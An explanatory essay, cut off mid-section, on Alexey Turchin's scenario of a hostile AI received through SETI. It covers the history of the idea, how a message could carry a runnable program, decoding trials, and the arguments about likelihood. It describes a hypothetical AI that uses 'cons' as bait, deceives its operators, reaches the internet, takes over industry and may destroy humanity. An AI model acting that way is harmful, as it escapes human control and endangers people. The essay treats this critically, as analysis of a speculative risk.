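# Alexey Turchin on the risk of receiving a hostile AI through SETI

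## From Hoyle's "A for Andromeda" to Turchin's 2018 paper

Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on global catastrophic risk, argues that astronomers who listen for radio signals from other civilisations could cause the end of human civilisation. A signal might contain the design of a computer and a program to run on it. The program might be an artificial intelligence designed to take over the receiving planet and use its resources to retransmit the signal. Turchin calls this a SETI-attack.

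According to the biographical note for his 2010 talk *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?*, Turchin was born in Moscow in 1973, studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, and was active in the Russian transhumanist movement. He also translated into Russian work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, and much of what he says about the powers of an alien program comes from them.

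SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, here means only using telescopes to look for signals that nature would not produce. METI means sending messages to possible alien civilisations, as radio astronomers did from Arecibo in Puerto Rico in 1974. Most of the debate about danger has concerned METI, because a transmission reveals our location to strangers. Turchin thinks listening is more dangerous. METI can cause harm only after aliens receive a message and act on it, whereas a hostile signal could be arriving now. Such a signal could also come from much further away, so there are many more stars and possible senders to consider.

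His argument also depends on Yudkowsky's concept of a "seed AI", a minimal program that can learn and improve itself without limit while keeping the goal its makers gave it. A sender would need to transmit only this small program, which would grow into a superintelligence after it arrived.

### Hoyle's story and what Turchin does with it

The idea of a dangerous signal is almost as old as SETI. Frank Drake began the first radio search, Project Ozma, in 1960. It inspired the British astronomer Fred Hoyle to devise *A for Andromeda*, a seven-part BBC serial that John Elliot scripted. The serial aired in the autumn of 1961, and Hoyle and Elliot turned it into a novel the following year.

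In the story, a new British radio telescope picks up a signal from the direction of the Andromeda galaxy. The scientist John Fleming works out that it contains instructions for building an advanced computer, along with a program and data for it. The government builds the computer at a military site in Scotland. Once running, it produces instructions for making living cells, and later for a human embryo, which quickly grows into a young woman. The scientists call her Andromeda, and the computer controls her. Fleming warns that the machine is working against humanity, but his warnings have no effect. According to the entry on *A for Andromeda* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, this is because offers of weapon systems and biological miracles tempt the government into exploiting the computer and the woman as much as it can. Finally, Fleming wrecks the machine, and Andromeda, free of its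 influence, destroys the only copies of the message.

Turchin's summary of the plot hardly changed between 2008 and 2018, and it agrees with this account except at the end. In the manuscript of his 2018 paper, *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, the heroes kill the girl by destroying the computer. On screen, she outlives the computer and seems to drown afterwards. This error is minor, but his summary also leaves out the destruction of the message, which bears directly on his argument. Hoyle's heroes win because one government holds the only computer and the only set of papers, and because the transmission from Andromeda has stopped, so nobody can record it again.

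Turchin keeps Hoyle's blueprint for a computer, the program that runs on it and the temptation that overcomes suspicion, but he drops the living being. Hoyle's computer needs Andromeda to act physically on its behalf, whereas Turchin's program could manage with an internet connection, by earning money online, ordering parts and hiring people who never learn who employs them. Biology still had a role in an earlier version, *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, which Turchin posted on the discussion site LessWrong. He imagined the program promising its owner immortality, asking for access to a laboratory and designing bacteria there that it could control remotely. The 2018 paper leaves out the bacteria and only mentions "advanced nanotechnology".

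A larger change is that more than one country can receive the message. In the LessWrong post, Turchin called competition between recipients the main threat, ahead of any bait the message might contain. In his scenario, the world learns that a message is coming from the Andromeda galaxy and that the Americans have already received it. Other countries then build radio telescopes and point them the same way for fear of missing a strategic advantage. If the Americans swear that they have not run the code and beg everyone else not to run it, their rivals will assume that they have gained something and want to keep it. Somebody eventually runs the program out of fear, ambition or curiosity. Destroying one computer does not remove the danger here, because other countries can still receive the signal. In the 2018 paper, Turchin replaced the Americans with "country A" and softened the point a little,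 describing competition between recipients as a danger alongside the bait.

Hoyle and Elliot had seen that the containment in their first story's ending would last only until somebody leaked the computer's plans. In their 1962 sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, a Middle Eastern oil state has a second computer, built from plans stolen from the Scottish original, and an international cartel uses it to attempt world domination, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the sequel.

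*Beyond the Beacon*, by the SETI astronomer Garrett (2026), supports this part of Turchin's case. Garrett points out that other observatories need the details of a signal to confirm it independently, and that after an announcement any suitably equipped facility can record it. In most realistic cases, then, the raw data would be widely available before anyone understood them. Garrett also counts large companies among the competitors, because some have the computing power, the AI and even the receivers to pursue a signal on their own, and no obligation to tell anyone what they find. Garrett does not share Turchin's view of the senders, and worries instead about rivalry among people, which would arise with a friendly message too.

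Finally, Turchin changes the program's purpose. Hoyle's computer sets out to dominate humanity, and in the sequel its makers have the half-benevolent motive of administering shocks to races that tend to wipe themselves out. In a SETI-attack, the program takes control of the Earth because it needs the planet, and probably the rest of the solar system, as material for a transmitter.

On LessWrong, Turchin gave two reasons for calling Hoyle's version fiction. Most scientists did not believe in strong AI, meaning machines with general intelligence, and nobody could make a new organism from its genetic code alone. Turchin did not share the doubts about strong AI, and he took back the point about organisms almost at once, guessing that this might become possible within ten years. The guess was reasonable, as biologists have since assembled a minimal bacterial genome from chemically made DNA, though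 they had to put it into an existing cell to bring it to life. Neither reason appears in the 2018 paper, where he summarizes Hoyle's plot and then turns to writers who had seriously proposed something similar.

### Moravec's copies and Carrigan's quarantine

The idea of a program that sends itself from planet to planet comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In Turchin's summary, people download an artificially intelligent program from space. It promises its owner new opportunities, deceives him, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys its hosts and uses their planet's resources to send its offspring to other planets. Turchin compares the program to a virus, or to a digger wasp, which stocks its nest with paralysed insects for its young to eat.

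Moravec also imagined a much shorter message with no program in it. It tells whoever decodes it to rebroadcast it in at least ten thousand directions at ten million watts, and ends with "Or else." The receivers have to guess what the threat is. The message works like a chain letter, and the sender needs to know only that the receivers can be frightened.

Hoyle's plot requires a hostile civilisation that happens to transmit in our direction. Moravec's program makes each planet it captures send out the same signal, so one such civilisation at any time in the past could be enough. Turchin expects hostile signals to be common because of this copying.

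Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, proposed a practical response to this worry. He too had begun with fiction, writing *The Siren Stars* with Nancy Carrigan, which ran in the magazine *Analog* in 1970. In *The Ultimate Hacker*, Carrigan (2004) argued that signals, like rocks from space, might carry contamination, and that astronomers should find ways to decontaminate them. NASA had quarantined the first Moon rocks in 1969 for similar reasons. He worried particularly about SETI@home, a project that sent telescope data to millions of volunteers' home computers for analysis.

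Programmers were scornful. In his 2005 blog entry *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it the most bizarre "movie-plot threat" to date. The fullest reply came from Marcus Leech. The SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005) introduced him as a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards.

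A computer normally treats incoming signals as data to measure, never as instructions to run. To get a signal run as instructions, an attacker has to exploit a flaw, which takes detailed knowledge of the particular machine and program. Hackers on Earth get this knowledge by studying the software or by probing it and watching how it responds, but an alien many light years away can do neither. In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, Leech made nearly every assumption he could think of in the aliens' favor, including that they would correctly guess we use binary code grouped into bytes. He still estimated that at Carrigan's data rate they would need about 80 million years of transmission to try all the ways of seizing control of a single program. They would then have to guess working code for a processor they had never seen, and after that the design of the networks through which the infection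 was supposed to spread. He concluded that an extinction-class asteroid was a far more serious concern.

Leech's figures rest on rough guesses, but the margin is so wide that better guesses would hardly make an alien virus plausible. In his final paper, Turchin grants that blind infection "seems implausible" and adds that human help is easy to get. His working draft, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, written no earlier than October 2016, mentions a newly reported hardware attack that could cross the boundary between regions of memory. That would help only an attacker who already knew the machine, and he left it out of the final paper.

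That reply refutes most of Leech's case. The senders do not have to know anything about our computers if the message describes a computer simple enough for any competent engineer to recognise and imitate in software. Leech's calculation depends on the senders' ignorance of human machines, but the engineers who decode the message know those machines and can do all the work he showed to be impossible from a distance.

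Carrigan had anticipated part of Turchin's scenario. By Turchin's account, Carrigan's second paper, *Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2006), raised the possibility of bait that would lead people to build a dangerous device, though Carrigan still held that a virus might get in unaided. *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), a Centauri Dreams blog article on the paper, quotes his warning that a message could easily be so large that its underlying intent would not be apparent. It also quotes his suggestion that we might have to "strap the chief astronomer to the receiving tower", as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens. A reader's comment beneath the article distinguished the two threats more sharply than Carrigan had. The reader wrote that a virus has to exploit a particular machine, but a Trojan horse could bring a description of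 its own architecture, and that once the signal was public, people all over the world would soon be running it. This is the core of the scenario that Turchin first drafted two years later.

In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), Michael Hippke and John Learned reject Carrigan's call for decontamination. They argue that if a message is complex enough to need a computer to analyse it, nobody can be certain of having made it safe, and a risk-averse receiver would have to destroy it.

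If the attack needs human help, it matters whether people would give it and whether they would be wrong to. In Carl Sagan's 1985 novel *Contact*, a fictional counterexample, astronomers receive instructions for a machine whose purpose nobody understands, and some people fear that it is a weapon. They build it anyway, and it carries a small crew across the galaxy to meet the senders and brings them home. Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, connects the novel with Sagan's belief that any species old enough to spend so much energy on signalling must be peaceful. Turchin reports an argument made by Sagan's characters, that aliens who wanted to destroy life on Earth could find simpler ways. He replies that this holds for neighbours, but that a message may be the only easy way for a very distant civilisation to reach us. The novel does not really settle the matter in Sagan's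 favour either, because his characters take much the same gamble as Hoyle's and learn what the machine does only by using it.

### Ten years of versions

Turchin developed his argument without first working through these predecessors. The earliest version is *Is SETI Dangerous?*, a 2008 draft on the Russian literary site Proza.ru. In it he says that he had been thinking about global risks every day for a year before he noticed this one, and that he found four other authors with similar conclusions only afterwards. He took this as a warning that there might be other dangers whose pieces nobody had yet put together. The draft already has the attack in fifteen steps and the comparison with Hoyle, but no estimate of probability. When a reader complained about the English, Turchin explained that he had written the text in Russian and translated it himself.

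In his 2010 talk, Turchin reduced the case to two premises. The first is that other civilisations exist at distances that allow radio contact but rule out travel. At the time he estimated these distances at between a thousand and a million light years. The second is that AI is possible as an ordinary computer program that develops itself.

The LessWrong post appears to date from 2013, the year the later working draft gives for its predecessor. Much of the text is older. Whole passages match the 2008 draft, and one sentence refers to "the current economic crisis of 2008-2010". The main addition is a calculation that the chance of human extinction through a SETI-attack this century is around 1 per cent, a figure the working draft repeats in its abstract.

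The final paper was published in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, which lists it as *The Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI* (2018). In the manuscript, Turchin thanks Yudkowsky for criticism on LessWrong and the Russian scientist Alexander Panov for detailed comments. Turchin drops the earlier 1 per cent figure and doesn't replace it with another. He writes that the combinations of conditions that would make an attack possible are "not very probable", "so the risk may be regarded as minor", although the consequence could be human extinction.

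In the same conclusion, he still writes that if SETI ever succeeds, the signal could quite possibly carry an AI with unknown goals. He had already written in the 2008 draft that we are probably alone in the visible universe. His advice, however, had become stricter. In 2008 and on LessWrong, he said he was not calling for an end to SETI. He suggested that people hold off building anything a message described until they had an AI of their own, and that they keep a dangerous signal secret, along with its content and source. In the 2018 paper, he calls the risk minor but writes that the best protection would be to postpone the search itself.

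## How a radio message could carry a working AI

In his 2018 paper, Turchin divides a hostile message into five parts: a beacon to attract attention, an introduction to the senders' language, bait, the blueprint of a simple computer, and a program to run on it. Only the program is essential. The other four parts are there so that astronomers notice the program, recognise what it is, know what to run it on and want to run it.

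Turchin then describes one possible attack from start to finish. He borrows his standard of proof from computer security, where a single hole shows that a system is unsafe, and the system counts as safe only once every hole is closed. A mistake in his scenario would therefore not prove that SETI is safe. This standard is reasonable for judging whether an attack is possible, but it leaves open how likely one is.

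### From the beacon to the bait

The beacon has to be visible from very far away and obviously artificial. Turchin's example is a star with a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm of structures that captures most of a star's light. In the LessWrong version, the sphere has gaps that open and close, so the whole star blinks over a period of minutes. A much weaker radio transmitter near the beacon carries the actual message. Astronomers find it because the beacon has made them look there. They have already done this with the star KIC 8462852, which they checked for radio signals after noticing its strange dimming.

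The radio signal is a stream of ones and zeros that repeats in a loop, so that recipients can compare copies and remove noise. Turchin thinks the senders would start with pictures. Eyes have evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth, so he expects anyone who can build a radio receiver to understand flat images of solid objects. The encoding resembles early television. The senders scan a picture line by line and mark the end of each line with one fixed pattern and the end of the picture with another. Recipients who notice the line pattern returning at equal intervals can stack the lines and see the image.

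The senders can then use pictures to define symbols. Senders and receivers both have radio equipment, so both should recognise resistors, capacitors and transistors. An image of a transistor next to a symbol defines that symbol. With enough of these pairs, the senders can transmit a circuit diagram for a computer.

The computer can be very simple. On LessWrong, Turchin chose the Post machine, which the mathematician Emil Post described in 1936. It has a strip of squares, each marked or blank, and a device that sits over one square at a time. It needs only six commands: mark the square, erase the mark, move left, move right, jump to another command depending on whether the square is marked, and stop. In the 2018 paper, Turchin credits these six commands to the Turing machine, a close relative. The later Wang machine has four commands. Turchin estimates that the circuit would need only a few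 tens of transistors or logic elements.

Any modern computer can emulate the device, so nobody would have to build it. The emulator stores a long list of ones and zeros in place of the strip, one number for the device's position, and another for the command it has reached. It looks up the command, changes the list or the numbers, and repeats. A competent programmer could write this in an afternoon. The same approach works for far more complicated machines, because every digital computer changes stored symbols according to fixed rules. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine can follow the rules of any other if it has a description of them. Given enough memory, the results are identical and only the speed differs.

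Speed would be a problem, however. A strip machine has to pass over every square between its current position and its target. A one-gigabyte program fills eight billion squares, so even at a billion moves a second, a single trip from one end to the other takes eight seconds. Turchin suggests an intermediate step in which the primitive computer produces a description of a faster computer, and the faster computer runs the main program.

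Turchin names four kinds of bait:

- **The humanitarian aid con.** The senders admit that the program is an AI but lie about its goals, and present it as a gift that will solve our medical and energy problems.
- **The absolute power con.** They promise the recipient power over other recipients, which starts a race to build the computer first.
- **The unknown threat con.** They warn of an enemy civilisation and invite us to join a "Galactic Alliance", which requires building an installation from their blueprints.
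- **The Galactic Internet con.** They offer access to vast databases to anyone who builds a more powerful receiver, which includes computers.

The senders might also disguise the message as private correspondence between two other civilisations, so that we think we are eavesdropping. Turchin admits that any of these offers could be genuine, but an honest message and a good imitation would look the same to us.

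Turchin relies mostly on Yudkowsky and Bostrom for what happens once somebody runs the program. In his account, the program deceives its operators, gets access to the internet, learns about the Earth within days and gains control of enough industry to operate without people. It then builds its transmitter and sends the same message on. It might attack humanity first to prevent resistance, even if destroying humanity isn't its goal.

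### Why one careless recipient is enough

Turchin worries more about the number of recipients than about the bait, partly because people are curious. If tens of thousands of people have the message, he expects somebody to run the program even if the senders offer nothing. If 10,000 groups have it and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of running it, the chance that all of them hold back is about 1 in 22,000. Real groups would influence one another, so the true chance could be much higher or lower. A convincing warning would make many of them more careful at once, while a rumour that somebody had already run the program would make many of them less careful.

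Rivalry between states makes restraint even harder. Telescopes and satellites can't detect a running program, so a government that has held back can't easily prove it. A government that expects a rival to run the program anyway also has less reason to refuse, because refusing would no longer protect anyone and it might lose whatever advantage the message offers.

Limiting the number of recipients would be difficult. Turchin compares news of a message to news of the atomic bomb, whose biggest secret was that it could be built. Anyone who knew the position and frequency might be able to record the message with a private dish one to three metres across, depending on the signal's strength. Garrett also lists running instructions that nobody understands as one of the risks of a message containing software.

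All this assumes that many recipients could run the program, which depends on its size and the computing power it needs.

### How much a signal can carry

Turchin proposes a rate of 100 bits a second, which he says would deliver around one gigabit in a year. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the signal would actually carry about 3.2 gigabits, or roughly 400 megabytes.

For comparison, Kimi K3 is a recent open-weight AI model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes. Kimi K3 and its successor each have 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

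| What the senders transmit | Size | Time at 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's share of the human genome, as Turchin guesses it | 15 megabytes | 2 weeks |
| The whole human genome | about 775 megabytes | 2 years |
| A one-gigabyte program | 1 gigabyte | 2.5 years |
| A one-terabyte model | 1 terabyte | 2,500 years |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 3,950 years |

Turchin expects a civilisation to be vulnerable for only a few decades, between building radio telescopes and building its own AI. A message sent at this rate would carry about 12 gigabytes in thirty years, so a model like Kimi K3 would be too large to arrive in time.

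The senders could transmit faster. At a million bits a second, Kimi K3 would arrive in less than five months. With the same antennas, this would take about 10,000 times the power, which a civilisation that can enclose a star could presumably supply. Fast transmission is harder between galaxies, where Turchin thinks a SETI-attack has the greatest advantage over travel. There he imagines senders enclosing a billion stars to draw a picture across their galaxy, which he estimates would hold about a gigabyte. If each star is either bright or dark, though, a billion stars would hold only a gigabit, an eighth of his estimate.

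They could also send something smaller, a seed AI that would do its learning after it arrived. Nearly all of a file like Kimi K3 consists of what the model has learned, and the procedure that did the learning is much smaller. The human genome gives a rough upper bound on a seed's size, since a generally intelligent brain grows from that short description. On LessWrong, Turchin guessed that a seed might take up only hundreds of kilobytes. Replying to a reader there, he put the first stage below one gigabit and suggested that it could download more later, perhaps from another transmitter.

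In principle this makes the size of the message manageable, but the comparison with the genome is generous.

The human genome works only inside a cell that can already read it, and a child then needs years of experience among other people. A seed AI would have to replace the cell and the experience with computing power and data, and the less the senders transmit, the more of the work has to be done on Earth. The genome also describes a brain of only human ability, so a program that could outwit humanity might need to be larger.

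Sceptical readers have objected that such a program would be harmless on a hobbyist's computer, and this seems right if it needs a data centre to learn. The recipients who matter would then be the governments and companies that own large data centres, and anyone who can rent enough time in one. That weakens the argument from curiosity much more than the argument from rivalry, because these recipients are the most likely to compete.

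### Whether anyone could decode it

Decius, a commenter on Turchin's LessWrong post, objected that even the first pictures depend on shared conventions. Receivers must guess that the information lies in the strength and timing of the pulses, that the pulses form a picture, and that the picture is drawn in straight lines. If the senders scanned their pictures in a spiral over a hexagonal grid, we would struggle to decode them. The end-of-line pattern must also never occur by chance inside a picture.

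Another commenter, Kawoomba, answered that only the first few conventions are hard. The senders could transmit the outline of a circle at several sizes. Most arrangements of the bits would look disordered, but one would show a circle, so receivers looking for the simplest pattern should find it. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes a method that searches a string of bits for order and could reveal the number and size of a message's dimensions.

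Senders could also begin with arithmetic. Richard_Kennaway pointed Decius to Lincos, a language that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published in 1960 for communicating with aliens by radio pulses alone. McConnell, a communication systems engineer, explains how the same approach could teach a programming language. Anyone who reads "1 ? 1 = 2" and "1 ? 2 = 3" can work out that the question mark means addition. Similar examples can define comparison, branching and storage, which are enough to build any program. Paul Fitzpatrick has developed a complete system of this kind, CosmicOS, with only four basic symbols.

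The LessWrong thread contains a small trial of the idea. Luke_A_Somers posted a number puzzle with no explanation, and ArisKatsaris understood enough of it to find two typos. ArisKatsaris also suspected that one passage was about prime numbers, because its examples used only small numbers, so Luke_A_Somers added more lines to correct that impression.

Turchin replies that the senders and receivers of radio signals have at least physics and electronics in common, and that these senders badly want us to understand. This answers the objection about the hexagonal spiral well, since only a careless sender would use one. It works less well for the bait, which has to convey promises and threats, because circuit diagrams are little help with those.

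A more technical objection is that some bits would be corrupted on the way. A single wrong bit can stop a program from working, whereas in a picture it only makes a speck. Turchin relies on repetition, which is slow. If noise corrupts one bit in a hundred, and receivers settle each bit by majority vote, they need about thirteen copies before they can expect a one-gigabyte program without errors. At 100 bits a second this takes 33 years, although several telescopes recording at once would shorten it. McConnell recommends the more efficient error-correcting codes that spacecraft and storage discs use. Data in such a code looks random to anyone who doesn't know the method, so the senders would first have to transmit the decoding program in plain form. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Annotated Cosmic Call Primer*, Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas also guarded against errors in their interstellar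 message, designing its symbols so that damage in transit would not turn one into another.

Many people would want to inspect the program before running it, but an emulator needs only the rules of the machine, so people could run the program long before they understood it. Inspection also might not help much. McConnell points out that even our own AI systems behave like black boxes, because they learn from examples rather than from written instructions. He advises caution about where we let an alien one run.

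### Trials with simulated messages

Frank Drake, who had carried out the first SETI search, sent a picture in binary code to nine fellow participants of a 1961 conference. Only Bernard Oliver answered, with a binary picture of an olive in a martini glass. Heller (2017) recounts this in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* and describes a much larger experiment, the SETI Decrypt Challenge.

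On 26 April 2016, Heller posted 1,902,341 ones and zeros on Twitter and Facebook, as a pretend message from a star 50 light years away. The number is the product of three primes, 7, 359 and 757, which suggests seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The first page showed a frame, the second counted upwards in binary and the third listed prime numbers. The fourth showed a wave, with units of length and time based on constants of nature. The last three showed the alien, its transmitter and its home. Heller asked six questions, including how tall the aliens were and how long they lived.

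The first solutions arrived the next day. By the deadline on 3 June, Heller had received 66 correct solutions from 71 people, including two school students. He estimates that about half were independent. Other solvers used online discussions, including a spoiler posted on Reddit on 7 May, and Heller also gave hints.

Heller's result supports Turchin's claim that strangers can recover pictures from a string of bits, but both Heller and the solvers were human. Heller notes that his questions told people what to look for, and that a real message might have several plausible readings.

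A Sign in Space was a harder case. On 24 May 2023, the Trace Gas Orbiter, a European spacecraft circling Mars, transmitted a simulated alien message to Earth. Three observatories received it, and the team published the raw data, according to *A Sign in Space* (2024) by the project's director, the artist Daniela de Paulis. The designers had tried to avoid human habits of thought. Scientific American reported that they ruled out a language-based message and worried even about using mathematics, because different societies represent it differently.

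About 5,000 volunteers gathered online and extracted the message from the radio data in ten days, according to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024). It looked like white dots scattered on black, and they called it the star map. Decoding it took another year. On 7 June 2024, Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli sent de Paulis the solution, a diagram of five amino acids.

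In *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, de Paulis quotes the solver's method, which treated the dots as the starting position of a cellular automaton, a grid that changes step by step under a fixed rule. The rule divides the grid into blocks of two by two cells, and wherever a block contains exactly one dot, the dot moves to the next corner. Hints in the message's header had suggested this rule. After 6,625 steps the dots formed the diagram, which would have dissolved one step later. The diagram's intended meaning is still unresolved.

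The long delay counts against Turchin's statement that there is "no doubt" people would recognise the pictures. This evidence is weaker because de Paulis wanted a puzzle that people would interpret in different ways, while Turchin's hypothetical senders want quick success. The solution also came from somebody who ran a procedure taken from the message to see what it would produce.

Neither trial included a substantial program, but a 2020 programming contest did. The organisers published messages from an invented alien civilisation, and contestants decoded them together. Their record, *Message From Space* (2020), has 42 entries, which begin with numbers, go on to arithmetic and logic, and end with a large program called "Galaxy". Mathew (2020), a contestant, reports in *ICFPC 2020* that he had Galaxy running within the three days of the contest. The contestants' description of the language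 was still incomplete, and he relied heavily on an outline of the necessary software that the organisers had posted, so the contest does not show that people could have run the program from the messages alone.

Even after the program ran, Mathew didn't know what it was for. He clicked on its images at random to find out, and connected it to the organisers' server because it wouldn't work without the connection. He had good reason to trust it, because everybody knew it was a game. With a real signal, people would be more suspicious, but they would also have much more reason to find out what the program did.

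## Why Turchin expects hostile signals to be common, and how likely he thinks an attack is

Turchin expects hostile messages to far outnumber honest ones, because a hostile message makes its receivers send it again. In his LessWrong post, he compares this to an infection. If a million harmless viruses and one dangerous one enter a body, the body soon contains trillions of copies of the dangerous virus and still only a million of the harmless ones.

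A single sender could therefore be enough, even one that died out long ago. Turchin counts every possible sender in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. If signals can cross billions of light years, perhaps through several relays, this includes billions of galaxies. The harm could also be accidental. He imagines a research program that studies other planets and reports home without hurting its hosts, until a mutation makes it "cancerous".

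If several hostile programs exist, those that deceive more kinds of civilisation and send stronger signals will leave more copies. Turchin therefore expects any hostile signal we found to be among the most effective. In his example, civilisations are about 100 million light years apart and the first appeared 5 billion years ago, which leaves time for 50 rounds of copying. This assumes that a civilisation falls victim to each signal as soon as it arrives.

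Selection also needs variety. A seed AI that preserves its goal and corrects errors in its copies would produce very little variety, so most of it would have to come from separate senders, and one rogue civilisation would no longer be enough. Turchin himself points out another difficulty, that selection for strong signals should let us see many of them from different sources, and we see none.

### Why anyone would start

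Turchin lists several possible motives for sending a hostile signal. A civilisation might want to remove future rivals, or to use up planets before another supercivilisation can. It might want a base ready for its starships, which at half the speed of light would arrive long after a signal. It might also want immortality, by transmitting its members as data. Carrigan estimated a person's memory at about 2.5 gigabytes, and Turchin reckons that a few exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could carry a whole civilisation. At the 100 bits a second he proposes for the first message, one exabyte would take 2.5 billion years, so this would need a much faster channel. He also mentions rivalry between factions, art, and purposes we couldn't understand.

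One objection is that this reasoning makes aliens too much like humans. Turchin replies that we can only hear from civilisations that build radio transmitters, and that those who transmit strongly must have something to tell everyone. Another objection is that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants. He answers with a story about bees that didn't have to understand the student who trained them. The student taught them to attack a green board, and they then chased away a watchman who always wore a green jersey.

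Panov suggested that most civilisations become more humane as they develop. Turchin answers that the cells of a fox are friendly to one another, but the fox still hunts mice. Even if Panov is right about most civilisations, one exception could start the chain.

### One infected civilisation against ten million healthy ones

Turchin tries to put a number on the advantage. In the 2018 paper, he estimates that humanity spends less than a million dollars on METI, about one hundred-millionth of its resources. An infected civilisation would spend a large share, as living things do on reproduction. He concludes that it would send ten million times as much, which implies a share of about a tenth:

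0.1 ÷ 0.00000001 = 10,000,000

If the galaxy held ten million healthy civilisations and one infected one, we would then be as likely to find a signal from the infected one as from a healthy one. The LessWrong post gave a ratio of only a million to one because Turchin used the budget for SETI, which pays for listening.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that healthy civilisations never devote a much larger share of their resources to transmitting than we do. Turchin says only that this proportion is "unlikely to change much". If they devoted a millionth, honest signals would outnumber hostile ones by a hundred to one in his example. A single civilisation that devoted a tenth would match the infected one by itself. Our own share is poor evidence for the assumption, since we have had radio for little more than a century and disagree about whether to transmit at all.

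He also assumes that all civilisations have equal resources, which probably understates his case. The Sun gives out about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so an AI that had turned the solar system into a transmitter could send signals with far more power than a civilisation like ours. But we can't tell from the ratio whether any infected civilisations exist, and if none do, the only signals to find are honest ones.

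### Ships that arrive soon after the signal

An AI that can take over a planet should also be able to build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves from material they find at their destination. Within a few million years, such probes could occupy the whole galaxy and prevent new civilisations from developing. On LessWrong, Turchin called this the most serious objection. Because our civilisation was able to develop, he concluded that there are no attackers in our galaxy and that any hostile signal must come from much further away.

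Commenters thought that distance didn't solve the problem, because probes travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the signal and wouldn't need anyone's help. The writer gwern added that a signal works only on a planet with an advanced civilisation, and only for a short period, and has no effect on the billions of dead planets around it. A probe could presumably use any of them.

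Turchin replied that probes might travel at only 0.8 of the speed of light, partly because slowing down at the destination is hard. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so at any moment the probes have reached 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, of the volume that signals have reached. He concluded that a SETI-attack is about twice as effective as sending probes. The same formula gives the advantage at other speeds. The last column shows how much earlier a signal would arrive than probes over the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years.

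| Speed of probes, as a share of light speed | Volume reached by signals but not yet by probes | Signal's lead at Andromeda's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 22.5 million years |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 2.5 million years |
| 0.8 | 48.8% | 625,000 years |
| 0.9 | 27.1% | 280,000 years |
| 0.99 | 3.0% | 25,000 years |

Another commenter, Tenoke, called "twice as effective" quite an overstatement, and gwern's point shows why. The signal's lead over the probes helps only if a naive civilisation, one with radio telescopes and computers but no powerful AI of its own, appears before the probes arrive. A continuous broadcast would catch such a civilisation however short its vulnerable period was. But Earth has produced only one in 4.5 billion years, so on a planet with the same history, the chance of one appearing in any given 625,000 years is about 1 in 7,000.

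The commenter Elithrion suggested that a sender could use both a signal and probes. Kawoomba objected that the signal would warn any rival superintelligence that probes were coming.

Turchin's better reply is that probes have probably destroyed every civilisation in the space they have reached, so we could only find ourselves outside it. Our risk therefore depends on whether we are in the region that signals have reached and probes haven't, however much space the probes have taken.

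In the 2018 paper, Turchin accepts that travel near the speed of light would make a SETI-attack useless. He complains that this argument is too general, because it would make all SETI useless: the aliens would arrive together with the news of their existence. But someone who makes the argument can simply agree that SETI will find nothing. He then describes two sets of conditions that would favour signals:

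- AI is above human level but falls short of superintelligence, interstellar travel is impossible, and many civilisations in our galaxy try to influence one another by radio.
- AI is powerful, but ships travel at only 0.1 to 0.5 of the speed of light. Civilisations as large as galaxies lie about a hundred million light years apart and send signals by engineering on the same scale. The seed AI is small.

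Both are rather narrow. The first requires an AI that can conquer a planet but can't leave its solar system, and the second requires civilisations that can rearrange a galaxy but never learn to travel faster than half the speed of light.

### Many victims, few senders

In his working draft, Turchin admits that his requirements for an attack partly conflict, because senders must be close enough to transmit a lot of data but too far away to come in person. He hopes a small seed AI would resolve this.

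Turchin argues that SETI-attacks also require naive civilisations to appear often, because otherwise there would usually be no one for a signal to deceive. But if most of these civilisations survive and build powerful AI, the universe will contain many advanced civilisations, and the nearest will be close enough to send ships. He concludes that most naive civilisations must die out before they become senders. Finding a SETI-attack would therefore be evidence that civilisations like ours usually go extinct, which affects whether running the program would be worth the risk. He later gave this as the main reason he had come to think an attack less probable.

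Turchin thinks signals between galaxies avoid the problem, because empty space is hard on ships and a sender can aim at a whole galaxy at once. These reasons address travel but do little about the shortage of victims. The target galaxy still has to produce naive civilisations, and if those civilisations usually survive, the galaxy will soon have advanced civilisations of its own.

### Barnett's shell

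In 2022, Matthew Barnett examined the risk using the "grabby aliens" model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues. Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) quotes their definition of loud, or grabby, aliens, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Hanson and colleagues use these aliens to explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. Once grabby aliens have filled space, no new civilisations can develop, so a civilisation like ours must appear before then. Hanson and colleagues also infer that grabby aliens expand at more than half the speed of light, since we would probably have seen slower ones coming.

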